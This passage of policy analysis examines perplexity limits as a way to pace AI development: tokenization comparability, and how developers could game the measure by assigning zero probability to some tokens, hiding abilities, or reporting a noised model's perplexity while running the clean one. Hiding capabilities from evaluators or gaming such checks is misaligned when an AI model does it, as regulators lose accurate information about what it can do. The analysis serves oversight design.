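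Labs are also hard to compare, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, because each measures loss on its own code and may divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 100. If one divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 80, their average losses per token are 1.00 and 1.25. Both problems seem fixable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think an outside party could fairly easily build a shared test set. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would remove the effect of the tokens.

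Gaming is harder to prevent. Larsen and colleagues describe a model that gives zero probability to any token containing the letter Z. Its perplexity on ordinary text is infinite, yet it could be extremely capable. Auditors would notice this trick at once but would probably miss some subtler ones. Larsen and colleagues therefore want auditors to read the training code and data, and perhaps to train the model further to bring out abilities the developer has hidden. They still support a perplexity limit as part of a wider set of rules.

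A lab could easily game a perplexity measure by adding noise to a model's weights, reporting the higher perplexity, and then running the clean version. Even an honest lab could not use perplexity to set a safe level of noise. If it added enough noise to raise a new model's loss to that of an older model that everyone considered safe, the new model might still have abilities from reinforcement learning that the older one lacked. A regulator would learn more from testing the noisy model on the long, dangerous tasks that the limit is supposed to prevent, using the strongest recovery methods available.
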